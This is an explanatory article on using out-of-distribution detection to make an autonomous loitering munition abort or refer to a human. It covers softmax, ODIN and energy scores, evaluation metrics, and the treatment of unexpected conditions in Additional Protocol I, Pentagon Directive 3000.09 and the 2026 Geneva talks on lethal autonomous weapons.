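# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for an autonomous weapon to abort or refer to a human

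## How a weapon could notice that it is outside its training

Out-of-distribution detection is a set of methods for recognizing when a running machine-learning system receives an input unlike the examples it learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a scene absent from its training, issues an alert and hands control to a human. In an autonomous weapon, the same kind of alert could abort an attack or suspend it while a human decides.

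An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States directive uses nearly the same words, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which can engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack enemy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, but it located them by their transmissions. Recognizing a tank in a camera image is much harder and calls for machine learning. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as an autonomous munition, reportedly uses AI to perceive and select targets and can operate without radio control. The American manufacturer Anduril, by contrast, reportedly leaves the final decision on each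 target of its Altius drones to an operator. A weapon that referred to a human only when an alarm flagged an unusual case would fall somewhere between these two.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on, carries a camera and a classifier. The classifier is a model that assigns each image to a class, and its developers trained it on ten types of military vehicle.

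Developers train such a model on examples instead of writing a definition of a tank into it. They collect images, label each one with the correct class, and feed them to a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. For each image, the network computes one raw score per class. If the correct class scores too low against the others, the training procedure shifts the adjustable numbers slightly to raise its score, and it repeats this over the whole collection many times. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a model built from examples instead of a written specification has no clear boundary to its competence.

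Suppose a combine harvester now drives into view, and the network computes a raw score of 4 for a self-propelled howitzer, 2 for one of the tanks and 0 for each of the other eight types. The usual last step, the softmax function, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten. The network therefore labels the harvester a howitzer with 78% confidence, and gives the tank 11% and the other types about 1.4% each.

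Subtracting 3 from all ten raw scores doesn't change these percentages, because softmax only compares the classes with one another. A bad fit to all ten types therefore doesn't show in the result. The highest percentage is always at least 10%, so the munition can still pick a type.

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that everything a model encounters in use comes from the same distribution as its training data. When this assumption fails, networks do not reliably become less confident. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) cites earlier work in which networks made high-confidence predictions on completely unrecognizable images.

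One remedy is to add an eleventh class, "anything else". Liang and colleagues object that the supply of possible outsiders is endless, so retraining on them becomes intractable. Some methods train on a sample of outsiders anyway, and that may well help, but the developers can leave things out of the sample. If they include lorries and buses but not harvesters, the munition has the same problem when it meets a harvester.

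### From sensor input to attack, abort or referral

A detector is the component that scores how unfamiliar an input is. The chain for one sighting goes like this:

1. The camera delivers an image, and software cuts out the part that might be a vehicle.
2. The classifier assigns that cutout to one of the ten types.
3. The detector computes an unfamiliarity score for the same cutout, say 0.62.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold that the developers fixed beforehand, say 0.50. A score at or above it raises an alarm.
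5. Without an alarm, the munition goes on to attack if the type is on its target list and its other rules allow it. With an alarm, it aborts, or it suspends the engagement and refers the decision to a human.

The third and fourth steps follow the rule in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detection methods. Other papers use the same logic with the score reversed, so that a high value means the input is familiar and a value below the threshold triggers the alarm.

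An alarm from the detector can change what the munition does next, but it does not correct the classifier, which still labels the harvester a "howitzer". The alarm has no effect unless somebody has decided in advance what it will trigger, and a referral to a human also needs a working radio link. Ferreira and colleagues treat detection and recovery as separate parts of a safety monitor, and they complain that most of the literature deals with detection.

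*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes detectors that use the classifier's own internals ("filters") from those that put a second algorithm around it ("wrappers"). A filter needs less computation, which presumably matters on a small expendable drone, but its performance is tightly coupled to that of the classifier it is supposed to check.

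### The harvester and the tank in snow

The harvester is an example of semantic shift, where the input shows a kind of object that was not among the training classes. In covariate shift, the object belongs to a known class but looks different from the training images because of weather, angle, sensor or background. An example is a tank of a type the munition knows, seen under snow and from a steeper angle than in any training image.

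Here x is the image and y is the true type. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines semantic shift as a change to labels that don't overlap with the training labels, so the true y of the new input had probability zero in training. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each type given the image, stays the same. For example, a tank in snow is still a tank. The network may misclassify it anyway, because it learned only an approximation of P(y|x) from the images it had, and its output could be anything for images unlike any it was trained on.

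Papers use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known objects with unusual attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes after a summer of training. Hodge and colleagues count a changed camera angle as semantic shift. A claim that a detector "handles semantic shift" could therefore refer to the harvester or to half of the snow case, depending on who makes it.

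The two cases also call for different reactions. For the harvester, all ten possible answers are wrong, so running the same classifier again can only produce another wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise that recovery from novelty should not depend on getting a better estimate. For the tank in snow, a cleaned-up image or a backup sensor might provide a better estimate.

Many researchers would say that the tank in snow should not raise an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025) states that the aim is to identify semantic shift, and that inputs with only covariate shift count as in-distribution because the classifier ought to cope with them. Zhang and colleagues take the same position, using the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. *ImageNet-OOD* contrasts this older aim, finding new classes, with a newer one, predicting when the classifier will fail. Under both aims, the harvester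 should raise an alarm. Under the newer aim, the tank in snow should raise one only if the classifier gets its type wrong, which seems closer to what a commander would want. The newer aim is also harder to check, because nobody on the spot knows whether the classifier got the type right.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of the time relied heavily on changes in appearance, even though they were designed to find new classes, so they could easily flag known classes that merely looked different. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested more methods and found that the combined task was still a significant challenge for all of them. This is the reverse of what the munition needs, because the snow would trigger the detector and a harvester in the same summer light as the training images might not.

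*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a case close to the snow example in real military data, using radar images of vehicles. The familiar data were simulated images that the researchers had artificially varied, and the detector flagged fewer than 2% of 10,000 of these. On one of the trained networks, it flagged 25% to 30% of 1,345 measured images, depending on a setting, although the networks on average classified the measured images very well. If the aim is to catch errors, most of those alarms were probably unnecessary. The flagged share also depended on the network, with about half of the original simulated images flagged on one and around nine in ten on another.

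The harvester is also hard to detect as out-of-distribution (OOD) because it is a big, angular machine whose unloading pipe, when swung out, looks like a gun barrel. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training classes near-OOD, and inputs that plainly do not, such as a photograph of open sea in this case, far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues report that detection performance often differs greatly between the two. Hodge and colleagues describe the harvester's kind of resemblance as a feature gap, in which two objects differ completely in meaning but share much the same shape and texture, the features the algorithm has to rely on.

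### The training data and the written domain

A weapon's developers will normally also have a written description of the conditions in which the weapon is designed and tested to work, called the operational design domain. Being outside this domain is different from being outside the training data.

Hodge and colleagues draw the difference as nested regions. W is everything the system could meet in the world, and C, inside it, is the written domain. M is the part of C that the model covers, which is never all of it because training data are never complete. B is made up of patches inside M where the model fails because of gaps in its data or faults in its learning. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies in C but outside M. A sign that the network failed to learn because the developers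 tuned the training for the best overall score lies in B.

Suppose the munition's written domain specifies daylight, open farmland, bare or snow-covered ground, a range of dive angles and a fixed geographical area.

| What the munition meets | Written conditions | Resemblance to training images |
|---|---|---|
| Known tank, bare ground, usual angle | Met | Close |
| Harvester in a summer field | Met | Poor, new kind of object |
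| Known tank, snow, steep but permitted angle | Met | Poor, known kind of object |
| Known tank just beyond the fixed area | Not met | Close |

The harvester and the tank in snow both lie in C and outside M. A detector is useful in these cases because a clock, a positioning receiver and an altimeter would not reveal a problem. The last row shows the reverse case, an ordinary tank two hundred metres past the boundary. A detector that uses only the image will not flag it, but a simple position check would. A weapon would therefore need both kinds of check.

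If the developers wrote "no civilian vehicles present" into the domain, the harvester would fall outside it. But the munition could detect that the condition had failed only by recognizing a civilian vehicle, and it was already bad at recognizing objects.

Region B is also difficult for the detector. Hodge and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but an image there may closely resemble training images that the network learned badly. A detector that relies only on resemblance to the training set could easily give such an image a low out-of-distribution score.

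### Misses, false alarms and how papers count them

A miss is an OOD input that raises no alarm, such as the harvester that passes as a howitzer. A false alarm is an in-distribution input that raises one. A stricter threshold catches more harvesters but also stops more attacks on familiar tanks. An alarm on the tank in snow is a false alarm if known classes always count as in-distribution, but a correct detection if OOD means anything unlike the training images.

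The most common summary figure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *In or Out?* (2023) explains it as the probability that the detector correctly ranks a randomly drawn pair of inputs, one familiar and one OOD, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a munition in flight uses only one, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss too many OOD inputs.

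FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, measures a detector at a single threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass. In one test, they showed shrunken images from a different collection to a network trained on a hundred classes of small photographs. Their method reached a seemingly good AUROC of 90.7%, but its FPR95 was 44.3%. At that threshold, it would have raised no alarm for about 44 of every hundred unfamiliar images and a false alarm for five of every hundred familiar ones. The test is from 2017, so its numbers don't show how well current methods perform, but any detector can score well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95.

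FPR95 also has an opposite meaning, depending on which group a paper calls "positive". *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two meanings without saying so. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, and so does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), where FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches at least 95% of the anomalies. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) keeps the older usage, so both meanings are still in use.

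As Liang and colleagues use the term, an FPR95 of 10% therefore means that one strange object in ten gets past the detector and could be attacked. In the other usage, it means that one familiar tank in ten sets off a needless alarm, while at most one strange object in twenty gets through. Anyone comparing two detectors for a weapon first has to find out which group each paper called positive.

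## What law and policy require when a weapon meets unexpected conditions

The threshold on a detector is an engineering choice, but the people who launch the munition also have legal duties towards the harvester's driver. The most detailed duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs attacks in wars between states. More than 170 states are parties. Türkiye and the United States are not, though the United States signed the treaty.

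### Duties under Additional Protocol I

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. States usually interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The treaty therefore sets no minimum accuracy for targeting systems.

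With an ordinary guided missile, a person chooses the target and can check it first. The autonomous munition selects its target after launch, so software checks the individual vehicle. Beforehand, the operator can find out whether enemy vehicles are in the area, how many civilian vehicles to expect and how often the classifier confuses the two.

The duty still rests with people. States discussed how that can work at talks in Geneva in the week of 31 August 2026, according to automatic, unofficial transcripts from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Kingdom read Article 57 as requiring judgements about expected effects and military advantage, which armed forces then carry out through controls on the weapon and its use. Israel said that system design and mission planning are among the ways to exercise judgement. The International Committee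 of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, although the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

Once an attack is planned or under way, Article 57(2)(b) requires that it be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Aborting would cancel the attack, and referring it to a human would suspend it. But the clause doesn't specify to whom the facts must become apparent. If the munition has no working radio link, its operator will not learn of these facts before the strike.

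That clause also sets a fairly high threshold, because "apparent" means more than "possible". Other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Read literally, this covers a building that everyone recognizes as a school but whose current use is unclear, whereas the munition has mistaken what the harvester is. Whether a detector's alarm amounts to doubt in the legal sense is a separate question.

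States also disagree about how much doubt is enough to trigger these rules. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

The United States disputes that the presumptions are customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 2015 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision moved closer to the protocol by telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. But the revision did not mean that the Pentagon accepted the protocol's wording on doubt as customary law.

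Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no test method, and states do not have to publish the result. Because of the words "some or all", reviewers who find a munition lawful against tanks in an empty desert must also assess its use over farmland if the armed force intends to use it there.

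### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for weapons that meet conditions their users did not intend. It replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The directive is internal policy that binds the department's armed services, commands and agencies. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities.

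It allows autonomous weapons, but most need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or ships by attacking incoming materiel. The munition over the farmland would not qualify for any exception, so it would need both approvals.

The key passage requires engagements to stay within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A system that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". These are the same two responses as abort and referral. The 2012 version already had the pair, with some differences:

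| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, geographic area, other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Terminate, or "seek" further human input | Terminate, or "obtain" further operator input |
| What testing, training and doctrine will achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon performs as described | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
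| Monitoring among the checks before fielding | No clause | A regime for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform with lost communications | Must not select and attack new targets by itself | No corresponding clause |

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when a weapon is jammed, because a munition can seek input by sending a request that nobody receives. The 2012 wording did not make clear that an answer had to arrive before the munition could continue. Under the 2023 wording, it would have to terminate the engagement if no answer arrived.

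The change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" seems to weaken the requirement, but it may also make it more accurate, since no number of test flights can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every environment it might encounter. The directive gives no figure for "sufficient". The 2023 text also keeps the old verb in its section on testing, which describes measures "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

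It is debatable whether the looser standard covers termination. The 2012 text included terminating or seeking input among the things that the measures would ensure. The 2023 text has a separate sentence in which the systems "will terminate" or obtain input, but that sentence is still in a list under "sufficient confidence". A strict reader could treat it as a requirement on the design, while a lenient reader could treat it as another result in which the department needs only enough confidence.

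The passage is also narrow, because its limits depend on what commanders and operators intend, not on the weapon's training data. Suppose an operator sets a one-hour window and a fixed area over bare or snow-covered farmland. If the harvester appears within that time and area, a weapon that tracks only its clock, its position and the weather would detect no breach of its constraints. The duty to terminate would apply to the harvester only if somebody had added an operational constraint such as "no unfamiliar objects", which the directive permits but doesn't require.

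Its glossary does cover this kind of event. It defines a "failure" as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended, and lists decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes. Designers must minimize both the probability and the consequences of failures. The glossary adds that this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A detector so strict that the munition always aborted would therefore not serve the policy's purpose.

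The requirement closest to out-of-distribution detection applies just before fielding, when senior reviewers must verify that monitoring is in place to spot changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs or use, and to deal with any that might lead to failures. A change in "data inputs" is more or less what a detector is built to identify. But the passage does not require the monitoring to happen on board, or for each image. Elsewhere in the directive, monitoring means that officials watch for changes that call for more testing. A team that reviewed recorded camera images every month could arguably meet the requirement, but its review would come too late to stop the munition from striking the harvester.

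Other provisions also work at this slower pace. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. A substantial change in the intended operational environment or target set can also trigger a new senior review if it takes the weapon outside what officials approved. Under the department's principle that AI should be "governable", systems must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. This comes close to requiring some form of self-monitoring but doesn't specify the method.

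Officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 waiver clause expressly said that the legal review could not be waived. The 2023 clause doesn't say this, but a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The United States has thus imposed on itself a duty much like the one in Article 36, although it is not a party to the protocol.

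In June 2026 the Pentagon ordered a review of the directive. The July 2026 Just Security article argued against overhauling its definitions. The text on the department's directives website is still the January 2023 version, so the duty to terminate an engagement or obtain operator input remains unchanged.

### The text that states negotiated in Geneva

A third set of rules is still being developed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023, its 128 member states mandated a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group worked by consensus, so a single objection could block a sentence, and it was not allowed to prejudge whether the instrument would be binding.

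The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what states had provisionally agreed by then. It prohibits the use of these weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires in the circumstances of their use. Because the test depends on those circumstances, a munition whose effects are predictable over a tank column in the desert could still fall under the prohibition over a farming district at harvest time.

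According to the United Nations transcript of the September session, Singapore insisted that "anticipated" does not mean perfectly predicted. It said the legal standard is forward-looking and based on a weapon's normal, intended or expected use. One mistaken strike on a harvester would therefore not prove a breach. It would be harder to defend an operator who launched the munition without any idea how it responds to farm machinery.

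The December text also lists measures that states "should" take, a weaker verb than it uses in its prohibitions. States should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This might matter for a detector that updates its criteria for familiar inputs during a mission, if those criteria count as mission parameters.

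The GGE on LAWS also said that states should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Because of the "and/or", either a remote off switch or a built-in mechanism without a radio link would be enough. The GGE did not specify what should trigger the mechanism. A timer that disarmed the munition after an hour would seem to satisfy the wording, although it would not protect a harvester that appeared after ten minutes.

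By July 2026 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had turned this into a draft report. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft kept the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. It added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC considered the draft a strong basis for negotiations but regretted that it no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its view, a weapon aimed at other military objectives is more likely to strike something that has returned to civilian use, such as a bus that carried soldiers earlier in the day. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it was or strengthen it.

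On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft that was weaker in several places. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful systems because some states rejected the verb "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The afternoon transcript records Chile's complaint that "explainable" had been removed while the other three qualities remained. Sri Lanka objected to the new words "as feasible" in the paragraph on human judgement, which it thought would turn a legal duty into an operational preference.

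That afternoon, states also disputed the prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Russia wanted to replace the language of prohibition with "must not be used" and add a passage from 2019 on considering risks such as unintended engagements and loss of control. The United States had "technical concerns" and said it had significant editorial suggestions. The Chair put the paragraph aside for further work. Türkiye also rejected wording on legal review taken from Article 36 of a protocol it had not joined.

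The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The debate does not make clear whether the December wording on effects or the deactivation clause survived. A United Nations transcript shows that the paragraph on legal reviews, number 38 the day before, had become number 37 by that evening, so somebody had probably dropped or merged a paragraph. The final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would show whether either clause remains. Two days after the adoption, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public.

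The Chair later presented the report to the committee preparing the next conference, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said that it contained prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria welcomed the consensus but complained that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

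The phrase "human judgement and control" was changed to "control and human judgement" after Israel objected that the earlier wording suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Singapore raised a practical problem with a proposed clause under which people would have kept the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Referral to a human would face the same problem if the target was approaching that fast.

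The final text is clearer about which weapons it covers. Before its adoption, the Chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers' purpose. A weapon that can identify, select and engage targets within a general class of objects falls under the description. The munition would therefore presumably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if it referred every alarm to a human, because it can attack without a human whenever no alarm sounds. The American definition leads to the same result because it also depends on what the weapon can do.

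The adopted elements are not binding by themselves. Türkiye stated for the record that they create no new legal obligations and that every "must" in them reflects only duties a state already has. Russia still saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

The Review Conference in November 2026 gave the expert group until late 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group may also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

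### Whether any text names out-of-distribution detection

Additional Protocol I, both versions of the directive and the December text do not mention out-of-distribution detection, and the Chair did not list it among his changes of 3 September. A detector might help a state meet several of the requirements in these texts, but the state could also try to meet them by limiting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter flight, or by having a human approve every target.

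Negotiators do name technical features. The GGE on LAWS named self-destruction and real-time machine learning in December, and the United States pointed out in the September debate that the convention's existing protocols set different rules for different mechanisms. Some of those rules limit failure rates. The amended protocol on mines requires that no more than 10% of certain anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days and that, with a back-up deactivation feature, no more than one in a thousand still work as mines after 120 days. The experts could write a similar limit for the share of unfamiliar objects that a weapon fails to flag, but they would first have to agree on which objects to count.

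## Scores taken from the classifier's own confidence

The simplest detectors use the classifier's raw scores for each class, called logits, and its softmax probabilities. The classifier already computes these, so the detectors need no second model.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed raising an alarm whenever the largest of these probabilities is low. If the munition's developers set the threshold at 90%, the harvester that the classifier called a howitzer with 78% confidence would trigger an alarm.

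That threshold is useless, though, if the network is 90% confident about almost everything. In one of their tests, a network trained on handwritten digits was shown random noise and averaged 91% confidence in the digit it chose. The detector still had an AUROC of 90%, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. Confidence scores can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when they are badly wrong as probabilities. Developers have to choose the threshold based on the network's scores for familiar images, without assuming that a score of 90% means a 90% chance of being right.

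The detector separated CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cars and trucks, from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The weakest result, an AUROC of 61%, came from a program that labels parts of speech. It was trained on newspaper articles and tested on blog posts, which were unusually close to the articles, and its confidence on the blog posts averaged 93%. A harvester shown to a classifier trained on howitzers may be closer to that case than to random noise.

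The same score also detects mistakes on known classes, which would help when the classifier mislabels a tank in snow. On CIFAR-10, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass".

### What softmax discards

Take a smaller classifier with only three classes: howitzer, tank and truck. A photograph of a real howitzer produces the logits 8, 2 and 0, and a photograph of a harvester produces 2, −4 and −6. In both cases the howitzer logit leads the others by 6 and by 8. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so both photographs get the same top probability:

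1 / (1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.997

A detector that uses the top probability cannot distinguish the two photographs, even though the real howitzer produced a strong response for its class and the harvester produced a weak one.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes the softmax score in two ways. The first is to divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. At T = 1000, every image's top probability is just above an equal split between the classes. These values are useless as probabilities, but the small differences between them can still rank images. At T = 1, the score depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, whereas at a high temperature the gaps between the top logit and all the others count about equally. For example, the logits (10, 4, −20) score lower than (10, 3, 3) at T = 1, because 4 is closer to 10 than 3 is. At T = 1000 they score higher, because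 the average gap is 18 instead of 7.

ODIN also alters the image slightly. For each pixel, the software works out whether a higher or lower value would raise the top probability, and shifts the pixel by a tiny fixed amount in that direction. It then runs the network again on the altered image. The top probability tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. But the munition would have to do a backward calculation through the network and a second forward run for every sighting.

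ODIN's gains varied a lot with the type of network. Liang and colleagues set the detector to raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images, then measured how many cropped photographs from another collection it missed. ODIN reduced the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3% with one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% with another type.

Liang and colleagues also tuned the temperature and the size of the pixel shift on 1,000 images from each collection of unfamiliar images they tested. The munition's developers cannot do this for an object they haven't thought of. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. If so, the developers could tune on other unfamiliar images instead. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removed the problem by changing the search for the pixel shift so that it needs no unfamiliar images.

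Changing the temperature cannot separate the howitzer from the harvester in the three-class example. Dividing the logits by 1000 shrinks the gaps to 0.006 and 0.008 for both photographs, so both score 0.335. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to moving the softmax score back towards the logits, and describes how this led researchers to use the largest logit directly. The largest logit is 8 for the howitzer and 2 for the harvester.

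### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits into one number, the energy:

E(x) = −T log Σ exp(z_i / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i. At T = 1, the howitzer has an energy of about −8.0 and the harvester about −2.0. An input with low energy counts as familiar, and one with energy above the threshold raises the alarm. Liu and colleagues also derived that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. This is −8.003 + 8 for the howitzer and −2.003 + 2 for the harvester. Both come to −0.003, because adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy.

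They found a similar real pair, in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar kind of photograph and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

The overall level of the logits can reflect familiarity because of how the classifier is trained. For each training image, training raises the correct class's logit and lowers the other logits by the same total. If three logits start at zero and end up at 6, −3 and −3, the energy falls from −1.1 to −6.0. Liu and colleagues argue along these lines that training lowers the energy of familiar images. Training doesn't directly lower the energy of an unfamiliar image, but it may do so indirectly through features the image shares with the known classes.

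This is only a tendency, because the training loss is computed from the softmax probabilities, which don't reflect the overall level of the logits. Training therefore doesn't directly prevent a harvester from getting high logits for every class.

Energy can also hide indecision, as the last two rows show (all at T = 1):

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
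| 8, 2, 0 | 99.7% | 8 | −8.0 |
| 2, −4, −6 | 99.7% | 2 | −2.0 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 98.7% | 5 | −5.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 33.3% | 5 | −6.1 |

Logits of 5, 5 and 5 give all three classes equal probability. The softmax detector would raise an alarm, but the energy score would rate this image as more familiar than one with a clear winner. That rating might be correct if the object is a known vehicle in fog. Even so, a commander would presumably want the munition to hold off when its classifier can't distinguish a tank from a truck.

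Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a CIFAR-10 network with six collections of unfamiliar images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax missed an average of 51.0% of these images and energy missed 33.0%. Even the lower rate would be worrying in a weapon, which would raise no alarm for a third of unfamiliar objects. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% with softmax to 91.9% with energy, and it fell on two of the six collections. One of these was the collection of house numbers that supplied the illustrative pair. Energy missed fewer house numbers than softmax at the 5% setting, 35.6% against 48.5%, but its AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was slightly lower.

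*TriScore* (2026) identifies another source of error in the raw logits. Some classes get systematically larger logits than others, even when the evidence in an image is no stronger. If "tank" logits are usually higher than "howitzer" logits, a harvester that resembles a tank will seem more familiar than one that resembles a howitzer. The proposed correction subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. This removes a fixed bias between classes, but a harvester that produces unusually high logits will still look familiar.

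### Why strange inputs can get confident answers

All these scores rely on the network responding less strongly to unfamiliar objects, but classifier training gives only indirect reasons to expect this.

The usual penalty for a training image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. At 90%, the penalty is about 0.105, and at 99% it is about 0.010. The penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the classes even after the network labels the image correctly. The total penalty covers only training images, so if none of them show harvesters, it is the same whether the network would call a harvester a howitzer with 35% confidence or with 99.9%.

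The network will still classify a harvester, by extending the rules that separate the known classes. Suppose a crude classifier separates tanks from howitzers by gun length alone, and its howitzer logit exceeds its tank logit by 3 × (length in metres − 7). An eight-metre howitzer barrel gives a logit lead of 3, so the classifier labels it a howitzer with 95% confidence. A harvester's ten-metre unloading pipe gives a lead of 9, so the harvester is labelled a howitzer with 99.99% confidence. The rule is sensible for guns of seven or eight metres, but its confidence keeps rising with length beyond that range.

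Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in a large family of real networks. A ReLU is a small operation inside the network that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Their proof goes roughly like this:

1. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input, z = Vx + a.
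2. Take any input x and multiply it by a larger and larger factor α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead of every other class without limit.
4. Softmax depends on these gaps, so the top probability tends to 1.

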